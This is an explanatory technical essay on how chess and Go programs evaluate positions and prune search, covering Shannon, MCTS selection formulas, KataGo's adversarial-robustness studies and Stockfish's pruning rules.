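# Explaining how learned game-playing evaluators judge positions and prune search

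## Game trees, evaluators and stated rules

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games rely on search and evaluation. Searching means trying out moves and replies in memory. Evaluating means judging a position without playing it any further, and the part of the program that does this is its evaluator. For about half a century, programmers wrote evaluators by hand as formulas over features that players have names for, such as extra pieces, weak pawns or an exposed king. Today's strongest programs instead use neural networks, which are functions with up to hundreds of millions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure.

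The networks judge positions much better than the old formulas did, but they output only a score, or a probability for each move, without a reason. How much of such a judgement can a person express as a stated rule, meaning a condition and a verdict that people can write down, check on a board and apply without the network?

### Why no program searches to the end

A game tree starts at its root, the position on the board, and branches into every available move, every reply to each move and so on, down to the leaves, where the branches stop. Chess has no hidden information or element of chance, so every position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that this is little help in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities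 by roughly a thousand, and a game of 40 moves has some 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a computer examining one variation per microsecond would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The division in fact gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years, and even a computer a trillion times faster would need about 10⁹⁴.

A program therefore looks a limited number of plies ahead, a ply being one turn by one player. It applies the evaluator at the leaves and carries the scores back to the root by a procedure called minimax: White picks the move with the highest score, on the assumption that Black will answer with whatever makes the score lowest. If f is the evaluator and P(i, j) is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, White at two plies chooses the i that gives

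max over i of [ min over j of f(P(i, j)) ].

In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and the root scores +1. Deeper searches alternate between choosing Black's best reply and choosing White's best move. Stockfish, the leading chess program, still works this way and uses a shortcut called alpha-beta to skip branches that cannot change the result.

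Shannon described two ways to use limited computing time. A type A program examines every variation to the same fixed depth. Three moves by each side produce about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes to examine at a microsecond each. The program would also stop at its depth limit even with a king in check. A type B program follows forcing lines until the position calms down, and ignores moves that do not seem worth the time. To select moves, it needs a second function, h(P, M), which rates whether move M in position P is worth examining. Shannon proposed high ratings for checks, captures and attacking moves, medium ratings for defensive moves and low ratings for the rest. The minimum rating a move needs to be examined rises as the search goes deeper.

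Shannon modelled type B on human play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the example Shannon reproduced, the master examined 16 variations and 44 positions in all. But Shannon also saw that a written rule for screening out moves could discard good ones. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks bad at first but is often very strong, because the opponent cannot safely take the piece. Early programmers still preferred type B. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, it stayed popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger; most programs today are closer to type A but keep some of type B's selectivity.

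### Evaluators written as rules

Chess programs, which players call engines, report their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +200 means White's advantage is worth roughly two extra pawns (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026, *PAWN*). The unit comes from the old practice of valuing pieces in pawns. The scale most beginners learn (knight 3, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) goes back to the Modenese school of the eighteenth century.

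Shannon built an evaluator on that scale. It adds up the difference in pieces, subtracts half a pawn for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (an isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on the files beside it), and adds a tenth of a pawn for each legal move a side has more than the other. Suppose that White has a rook where Black has a knight, but is a pawn down, with one isolated pawn and slightly fewer moves, and that everything else is equal:

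| Feature | White | Black | Centipawns each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 2 | 1 | 500 | +500 |
| Knights | 1 | 2 | 300 | −300 |
| Pawns | 6 | 7 | 100 | −100 |
| Isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Legal moves | 31 | 35 | 10 | −40 |
| Total | | | | +10 |

White's advantage of a rook for a knight is worth almost nothing here, and the table shows what offsets it. Readers can check each line by counting. This evaluation is a fully stated rule built from named features, which are measurable properties of a position that players have a word for.

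The formula is also crude. Shannon called the weights for pawn weaknesses and mobility rough estimates, and wrote that "probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counter examples". Such a formula makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it shows White 900 centipawns ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next ply.

Arthur Samuel of IBM let his checkers program set its own weights. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program scored positions with a weighted sum much like Shannon's. Samuel fixed the term for material (a king counted one and a half times an ordinary piece) and supplied 38 other features, of which the program used 16 at a time. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. After each of its moves, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with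 the score from a later search. If the two differed, it gave more weight to the features that had pointed towards the later score. It moved features that repeatedly proved useless to the back of a reserve list and replaced them with others. If Alpha won the game, Beta adopted its formula.

After 28 games, people who played the program called it a better-than-average player. But at least 20 different features had held the top weight at some point, and two had returned to the top with their signs reversed. So a list of weights can be easy to read and still poorly describe what matters in the game. Samuel also reported that every attempt to define some concepts that checkers experts seemed to use had failed, while some useful terms had nothing to do with checkers lore. One of them was the second moment of the pieces about a diagonal of the board, a quantity from mechanics. In a follow-up, *Some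 Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel found that a table technique worked much better than the weighted sum, but the program still could not outplay masters.

Chess programmers developed the weighted sum into elaborate evaluators. Up to version 11, Stockfish used a handcrafted evaluation, which *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes as based on concepts such as piece position, piece activity and the phase of the game. It had terms for material, pawn structure, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, most with one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame.

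Its later development is easiest to describe in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 predicts about 91 per cent. Tang and colleagues cite ratings of 2747 for the first Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18, so the older program should score less than half a point in a hundred games against the newer one. Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. For example, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) mentions a chess network rated 2895 against humans playing fast games online and 2299 in a tournament of engines.

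Stockfish 12 introduced NNUE, a small neural network that the program can update very quickly from one position to the next. The Stockfish wiki, as quoted in the Lichess forum post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, put the older handcrafted evaluation, a set of stated rules, about 250 Elo points behind the network, which corresponds to a score of roughly 19 per cent. The developers kept the old code for a while, for positions where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy, then deleted it in August 2023. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* calls it "probably the best of its class", puts it at about a quarter of the program's code, and reports three tests of 100,000 games each in which removing it lowered the program's rating by around 2 Elo. Version 16.1 was the first release without it, and Stockfish's announcement described the evaluation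 as fully neural.

### Evaluators that learn from self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, uses no hand-written features. Its network receives the current and recent positions of the pieces, plus a few counters. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Miłosz and colleagues combine these into an expected score by adding half the probability of a draw to the probability of a win. A position with 50 per cent wins, 30 per cent draws and 20 per cent losses thus has a value of 0.65.

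Both outputs come from self-play, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) sets out the loop. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree by repeated visits and sends more of them to moves that look promising. The policy supplies the prior, an initial opinion on where to look, and the value scores each position the search reaches. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the share of visits each move received and its value comes closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next round of games. In the form that Maharaj and colleagues give for AlphaZero, training minimises

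(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result (+1, 0 or −1), v the predicted value on the same scale, π the visit shares and p the policy. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. The middle term is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares, so if a search gave 70 per cent of its visits to one move and 30 per cent to another, 70 and 30 are what the network should learn.

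This loop uses no human reasons. The policy learns how often a search visited each move, which is not quite the same as learning which move is best. Miłosz and colleagues call the visit counts a noisy proxy for the move most likely to win when the network plays without a search. A low probability means that searches seldom spent time on moves of that kind in similar positions, not that anyone refuted the move.

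A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result to the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that flow through the layers, called activations, vary with the position, and researchers inspect them to learn what the network has computed. AlphaZero's layers were convolutional, meaning each combined the numbers for a square with those for its neighbours.

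Leela's recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each of the 64 squares has its own token, a list of numbers that initially records which piece stands there now and which stood there in each of the previous seven positions. The layers then mix information between squares through attention. Each square's list takes in a weighted blend of other squares' lists, and the network computes new weights for every position. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. In an example from *Chessformer*, a white rook on c1 attends to a pinned black knight on c5. One component of the attention picks out important pieces, another picks out squares a rook's move away, and both pick out the knight. BT4, a Leela network that interpretability researchers often study, has 15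 layers with 32 heads each, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and holds 1,024 numbers per square. Because every token belongs to a square, researchers can examine what the network holds about f7, for example, after the tenth layer, which is harder to do with many other designs.

Such networks play well without search. Monroe and colleagues had a Leela network of 191 million weights play the move with the highest policy probability. It reached 2374 ± 37 Elo on a scale anchored to an engine tournament, and solved 93.5 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles.

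With search, the best programs are far stronger than any human player, and Stockfish leads in chess. *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (VandeVondele, 2026) dates version 19 to 5 September 2026. In the Stockfish team's tests, it gained up to 44 Elo over version 18. Stockfish won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines, in early 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela lost the final the season before, but with the transformer design it has finished ahead of Stockfish three times in TCEC's shorter events. The Stockfish team has also used a Leela network to rescore its hundreds of billions of training positions. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, and by January 2020 the Stockfish team rated its version 11 at 150 Elo above the version AlphaZero had beaten.

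KataGo, the open-source counterpart for Go, also learns by self-play. The KataGo training site lists a release of 29 July 2026 as the first official one to support transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than KataGo's earlier networks. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start.

### What there is to explain

"Why did the program play that?" can mean several things. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) uses the classic bishop sacrifice on h7 to show why evaluation needs search. Material is level and White has a little more space, which suggests a small advantage, but a few moves of calculation show that White gives mate or wins material. The question could be why the program scores the position as it does, why it prefers the sacrifice to a quiet developing move, or why it spent almost no time on thirty other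 legal moves. Explaining the score may not explain why those moves were neglected, because in a program like Leela the policy directs the search towards certain moves before the search has scored anything, and in Stockfish written cut-off rules do much of this narrowing.

An older dispute about human chess masters also concerned how players ignore most moves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that masters see which moves matter without applying rules. His best evidence came from his opponents' records of players thinking aloud. In these records, a player counts out moves and replies only after focusing on some part of the board, such as an undefended rook, and the record contains no procedure that led there. Dreyfus called this first step "zeroing in". In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a demonstration in which the international master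 Julio Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud at about one per second. Kaplan still held his own against a somewhat weaker master. If he had been reasoning from rules, the addition should have interfered with his play. This was an informal trial of one player, and at most it is evidence against rules that a player applies consciously.

Herbert Simon and William Chase attributed the same skill to memory. In 1973 they showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. When the position came from a real game, a master put back about sixteen pieces, a good amateur eight and a beginner four. When the same pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished. Masters have therefore stored a great many familiar groupings of pieces, tens of thousands by Simon's estimates, rather than having better memories in general. If each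 grouping calls up a plausible move, recognition acts like an if-then rule, quickly and without the player noticing. That would be enough to explain zeroing in, though rebuilding a position is a different task from choosing a move in it.

The two camps largely agreed that masters cannot state what they know. Klein retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder. When the program kept making a bad move, Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with the move so that he could fix the program. The player answered, "Nah, you just don't play like that". A master's fifty thousand stored patterns may consist of rules and still not help someone who wants to write one down.

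A stated rule should meet four criteria. It should be faithful, meaning that its judgments match the evaluator's outputs on positions that were not used to make the rule. It should also cover many positions, whereas advice about when to sacrifice a bishop on h7 applies to very few. It should be brief, as measured by how many conditions and numbers it contains. Finally, a person should be able to use it during a game, either to predict the program's choices or to play better.

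These demands conflict. A printout of Leela's 191 million weights has perfect fidelity and complete coverage, but nobody could read it. The rule "Put rooks on open files" is short and any club player can follow it, but it fails in many positions. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation was between these extremes. Programmers could read every term and it scored every position, but no one could have worked through it during a game. Shannon remarked in 1950 that a program's designer could in principle calculate its every move but in practice would never have the time. Fidelity figures can also be misleadingly high. If one side is a queen ahead in most of the test positions, simply counting pieces will agree with almost any evaluator.

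## How a policy and a value function narrow the search

A program like AlphaZero adds positions to its game tree one at a time, using one visit for each. AlphaZero made 800 visits per move during training, whereas three moves by each side in chess lead to about a billion positions. The lines the program examines therefore depend on how it distributes its visits. The rule for distributing them fits on one line and can be checked by hand, but its inputs come from the network.

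### One visit, step by step

A visit begins with selection. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then the reply with the highest score from the opponent's point of view, alternating until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In the expansion step, it adds that position to the tree. For evaluation, it runs the network once on the position, which yields a prior for every legal move and a value for the position. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead. Older programs of this family finished each visit with a random game, hence the name Monte Carlo. During backup, the program carries the value up the path to the root and updates the average for each move along the way. It flips the value's sign at every ply because one player's gain is the other's loss. If a move averaged 0.20 over nine visits and the tenth returns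 −0.30, its new average is 0.15.

In a match, Leela finally plays the move with the most visits. The selection score that steers all of this is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here s is a position and a is a legal move in it. Q(s,a) is the average value returned by earlier visits to the move. It runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so an expected score of 0.65 corresponds to a Q of 0.30. P(s,a) is the prior. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that the policy favours or the search has seldom tried. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) sets c to 1.1 for KataGo. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Leela's c defaults to 1.745 and grows slowly as visits accumulate.

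An unvisited move has no average value yet, so the program has to assume one. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes a version that starts every move at zero, the value of a draw. KataGo takes the value of the current position and subtracts 0.2 · √E, where E is the total prior of the moves already tried. Once the likely moves have been tried, an untried move therefore counts as somewhat worse than the position as a whole. Leela also applies a reduction in matches, but in self-play training it gives untried moves at the root the value of a certain win, which in practice makes the search try each of them at least once.

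Suppose that c is 1.5 and that a position with four legal moves has had 100 visits:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.377 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.173 | 0.373 |
| C | 0.09 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.225 | 0.345 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | −0.05 (assumed) | 0.150 | 0.100 |

A narrowly gets the next visit, and D is far behind. Each visit to A shrinks its bonus, so B overtakes A after two visits if the averages don't change.

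### Soft pruning

D can catch up only because √N(s) keeps growing. Its assumed value trails A's average by 0.30. Leaving out A's own small bonus, D gets its first visit when its bonus covers that gap, which I write as Δ: c · P · √N = Δ. Solving for the number of visits gives

N = (Δ / (c · P))².

With Δ = 0.3, c = 1.5 and a prior of 0.01, √N is 0.3 / 0.015 = 20, so the first visit comes after about 400 visits. With a prior of 0.001, √N is 200 and the first visit comes after about 40,000. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so a prior ten times smaller makes it a hundred times longer. Including A's bonus raises the waits to about 550 and 41,000 visits.

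This is soft pruning. No condition ever excludes D, but a search that stops at 300 visits will not have looked at it.

The gap matters as much as the prior, because it is squared too. In the example, KataGo's formula would give D an assumed value of about 0.03 instead of −0.05, which cuts the wait to roughly 210 visits. These counts are visits to the position in which D is available. If that position is deeper in the tree and receives 5 per cent of the root's visits, a wait of 400 visits there takes 8,000 visits at the root.

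A poor value on the first visit can keep a move from being searched again for a long time, just as a low prior can. Suppose D is a sacrifice and the network scores the resulting position at −0.5. D now trails by 0.75, and its bonus has halved because 1 + N(s,a) has risen from 1 to 2. D gets its second visit when 0.015 · √N / 2 reaches 0.75, after 10,000 visits.

A move that keeps trailing by Δ collects about c · P · √N / Δ visits. Its visit count never stops growing, but its share of all visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The search never stops playing the worse machine, but plays it less and less often. If D kept trailing by 0.3, it would get about 50 visits out of a million.

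*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tested how quickly search recovers from a misleading prior, using 8,648 puzzles in which the right move led at some middle layer of Leela's network but not in its final policy. With a single node, Leela plays the policy's first choice and so solves none of them. It found the first move of the solution in 53.7 per cent of the puzzles with 8 nodes, 92.0 per cent with 128 and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. These were fairly mild cases, as the policy still gave the solution a median prior of 0.159. The errors that persisted under search had more to do with the value function. In a separate test with Leela's training settings, where the search stopped after a median of 861 visits, Leela preferred another move in 49 of the puzzles. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49, but Leela's value function rated the position after it as losing in most of them.

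### What the policy learns from visits

Because the self-play loop trains the policy on visit shares, it can shut out a move such as D altogether. In a search of 800 visits, with a prior of 0.01 and a steady gap of 0.3, D gets a single visit, or 0.125 per cent of the total. If the network learned exactly that share as its prior, the next search of a similar position would need about 25,600 visits to reach D, so a search of 800 visits would never test whether the earlier verdict was right.

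When the search finds no evidence favoring one move over another, the training loop preserves the policy's existing preferences. Wu points out that if all moves have the same value, the selection rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so the policy is trained to reproduce roughly the same priors. Short searches have a similar effect because they seldom stray far from the policy that guides them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* states that training can only learn from what the prior lets the search find.

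A prior therefore summarizes many past searches, but it doesn't show whether they refuted similar moves, dropped them after one bad evaluation or hardly ever reached them. A player who asks why Leela ignored a move can look up the move's prior and work out how long the search would have had to run before trying it. Neither number is the kind of reason a coach would give, such as "it leaves the back rank undefended".

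### Giving neglected moves a chance

To address this problem, AlphaZero added random noise to the priors at the root during self-play. KataGo does the same, making each move's new prior three quarters of the network's prior plus one quarter of a random number. The random numbers come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of shares that add up to one. With KataGo's settings for Go, a few moves receive most of the total and the rest almost nothing. If a move with a prior of 0.001 draws a share of 0.4, its prior rises to about 0.10. With the gap and constant used above, its wait drops from 40,000 visits to 4.

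Noise helps less than this suggests, because of the poor first evaluation. In informal tests, Wu saw good moves that noise had brought up for a visit, received a negative value and then got no further visits. KataGo therefore forces some. Once a root move has had any visit, it must receive at least

√(k · P · N)

visits, where P is the prior including noise, N is the number of visits so far and k is 2. Until the move has reached that minimum, KataGo sets its selection score to infinity. A prior of 0.1 in a search of 600 visits entitles a move to 11. The square root makes this minimum grow more slowly than the search, so a bad move's share still tends to zero.

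Most noise moves are bad, however, and a policy trained on the raw counts would learn to predict them. KataGo corrects the counts before training, a step Wu calls policy target pruning. It removes forced visits from every move except the most visited one, as long as the move's selection score stays below that of the most visited move. Suppose the most visited move has a score of 0.28 after 600 visits, and a noise move with a prior of 0.1 has an average of −0.3 after its 11 forced visits. With c at 1.1, KataGo can remove seven of them. The noise move scores 0.24 at four visits but would score 0.37 at three, so the ordinary rule would have given it the fourth visit anyway. If its average were 0.3 instead, its score would already be above 0.28 and all 11 visits would count. KataGo also drops any move left with a single visit from the target.

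Wu's figure comparing two small networks shows that the corrected one puts less probability on bad moves near the edge of the board. In separate experiments, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that forced playouts with target pruning also sped up learning in a different self-play method, though it describes this evidence as not definitive.

Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant, replaces the rule at the root. In *MiniZero* (2023), which applies it to Go, Othello and video games, the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's log-probability under the policy and keeps the moves with the highest totals. This favors likely moves but sometimes keeps unlikely ones. Sequential halving then divides the visits among the remaining moves. In *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures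 without prior knowledge* (2023), a program that designs chemical separation processes has a budget of 200 visits. Sixteen candidates receive 3 visits each, the best eight another 6, the best four another 12 and the last two another 28.

In such a search, a move outside the initial sample gets no visits. The benefit comes from what the network learns afterwards. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that the training target uses values instead of visit counts. These are the search's averages for moves it tried and the value network's estimate for moves it did not, so a move no longer looks bad merely because the search had too few visits to try it.

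All these devices work mainly during training. In match play Leela adds no noise, but it flattens its priors by raising each one to the power 1/1.359 and rescaling them to add up to one. For the four moves in the table, this raises D's prior from 0.010 to 0.026 and cuts its wait from 400 visits to about 60.

### Search as a compromise with the prior

AlphaZero's designers put the selection rule together by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what it computes. They showed that the shares of visits approximate the distribution π that maximises

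Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, π).

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from π. Maximizing it alone would put all the probability on the move with the highest Q. The second term penalizes departures from the prior. KL(P, π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(a) · log(P(a)/π(a)) over all moves. It is zero when π equals the prior and infinite if π gives zero probability to a move with a nonzero prior, which is why the search never drops a move completely. The weight λ is close to c/√N for large N, so the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate. Each visit goes to the move for which an extra visit would raise the whole expression fastest.

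The best distribution has a simple form,

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a)),

where u is the one number that makes the shares add up to one. Frankston and Howard offer a plain reading: these are the shares at which all moves have the same selection score, if one ignores the "1 +" in the rule. For the priors and values in the table, the formula gives A 69 per cent at 100 visits, B 25, C 5 and D 0.35, which is almost exactly how the visits fell. At 10,000 visits with unchanged values, A has 91 per cent, B 7.5, C 1 and D 0.05.

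Grill and colleagues prove that, if the values stay fixed and each move is credited with one extra visit, no move's share of the visits differs from the ideal by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. With 30 moves and 800 visits, that is 3.5 percentage points. With few visits the error is large. They note that a promising discovery needs many more visits before it shows in the counts, and that some moves are not tried even once unless the budget is big. They therefore replaced the counts with the exact formula. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the new version did much better than the old one with 5 simulated moves per decision, and the two performed equally well at about 24. Frankston and Howard built a board-game search on the same formula. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, their networks became as good as conventionally trained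 ones in about a third of the training time.

This result gives a stated rule for how the search will divide its effort among moves. Anyone who has the priors (P) and the values (Q) can compute the division with a formula that covers every position and is close to exact in long searches. Few parts of a modern game program can be explained so completely. However, the formula takes P and Q as given and doesn't explain why they have the values they do.

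### Strength with and without search

Selective search let AlphaZero compete while examining far fewer positions than its rivals. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions per second. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second in chess, according to DeepMind's 2018 paper, against 60 million for the Stockfish version it defeated. This thousandfold difference reflects more than selectivity, since AlphaZero also spent vastly more computation on each position and ran on special hardware.

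Much of the playing strength now comes from the network itself. The Leela network used for the puzzle test, with about 95 million weights, played on the website Lichess without search. Its ratings, from the fastest time control to the slowest, were 2306 in bullet, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. With search, Leela is among the strongest engines in the world.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, judged that, without search, the strongest KataGo network of that time played Go about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits for KataGo's December 2023 network.

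### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Both of these Go papers are about how such programs lose. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During tree search, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

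The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. It created positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then added a hand-written rule that barred KataGo from passing as long as a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Training a new attacker against the repaired program exposed a weakness that was much harder to fix. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of such a game, KataGo's value function puts KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

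Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the attacker. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games played without the passing rule. More visits helped only slowly. The attacker still won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72 per cent of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

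The way the search works suggests why extra visits do so little. Search repairs a bad prior when the values at the leaves are sound, as they were in most of the Leela puzzles. Here the value is wrong throughout the subtree. A move that would rescue the ring gets no higher Q than a move elsewhere, because KataGo scores the ring as safe in both cases. The error shows up only in lines that continue to the capture, and nothing in particular steers the search toward those lines. However, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search.

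People can learn to use the attack without computer help. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Tseng and colleagues say it is also easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack. The evaluator therefore lacked a piece of Go knowledge that people can state and apply.

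KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits. Both teams then trained new attackers against improved programs. Tseng and colleagues also tried two other defences. They had an attacker and defender take turns learning from each other for nine rounds, and they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network.

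| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same network | The same attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
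| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two results come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. However, training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, and every defence worked far better against known attacks than against new ones. Small changes in the shape of the ring or the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human player, were enough to bring the weakness back.

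In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network misjudges rings because it is convolutional. Such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so it may learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. The transformer was a test of that idea, because its layers can link any two points directly. It still lost, and with 512 visits it lost 2.5 per cent of its games even to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Convolution alone is therefore not the cause, although Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would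 do better.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring position with those on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed sharply in a few channels, each holding one number per board point. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results show where the network handles rings differently, but not what it computes there.

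Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only opponents with its own habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games and fails elsewhere. The visit-count loop would help such a flaw persist, because if both sides give low priors to the moves that build and besiege rings, few training games contain those moves and the value function has little chance to improve on the resulting positions. Neither team tested this directly, for example by training KataGo against a varied population of opponents.

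## Written pruning rules around a learned evaluation

Stockfish's network only scores positions, while Leela also has a policy network that leads its search to give unlikely moves few visits. In Stockfish, conditions that programmers wrote in code determine which moves the search skips or examines less deeply. This is hard pruning, and anyone with the source code can trace a cut to the line that made it.

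### Alpha-beta, the cut that costs nothing

Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The program has searched A completely and found it to be worth 3. It turns to B, and Black's first reply holds White to 2. Black has two more replies, with unknown scores x and y. The position at the root is worth

max(3, min(2, x, y)) = 3

whatever x and y are. If one of them is enormous, Black won't choose it, and if one is terrible for White, B is even worse than it looked. The program can leave both replies unsearched and still get the move and score that a full minimax search to the same depth would give.

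Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, called alpha-beta the most reliable pruning method in popular use. It is named for two bounds that the program carries through the tree, both scored from the point of view of the player to move. Alpha is the score that player can already get elsewhere. Beta is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position, having a better option earlier in the tree. Once any move's score reaches beta, the program stops searching that position, which is called a cutoff.

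The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 30 moves in every position, a search of six plies has 729 million final positions. The program would have to score all of them with the worst order, but only 53,999 if it always tried the best move first. Stockfish therefore starts with the best move it has stored from an earlier search of the position. It ranks quiet moves, those that neither capture nor promote, mostly by how well similar moves have done in the search so far.

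With alpha-beta alone, Stockfish would search far less deeply than it does. Its other rules prune more, but they can be wrong. The conditions and constants given here for these rules come from Stockfish's 2025 source code, and developers have changed many of the constants since. The code measures scores in internal units smaller than centipawns. By a rough formula in the same file, an advantage of 356 units gives an even chance of winning.

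### Null-move pruning

In null-move pruning, the program skips the current player's turn, which chess forbids, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the score still reaches beta after the opponent has had two turns in a row, the program assumes that a real move would reach it too and stops searching that branch. Stockfish's *General terms*, a glossary for developers, gives essentially this reason.

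Stockfish tries the null move only where it expects a cutoff and where the evaluation is already high enough. At a remaining depth of 12, the network's score must exceed beta by at least 418 − 19 · 12 = 190 units. The reduction is

R = min((eval − beta) / 232, 6) + depth / 3 + 5,

with each fraction rounded down. If the score is 300 above beta, R is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, so the program searches only two plies after the pass instead of eleven after a real move. A threat that takes the opponent longer than that to carry out goes unnoticed.

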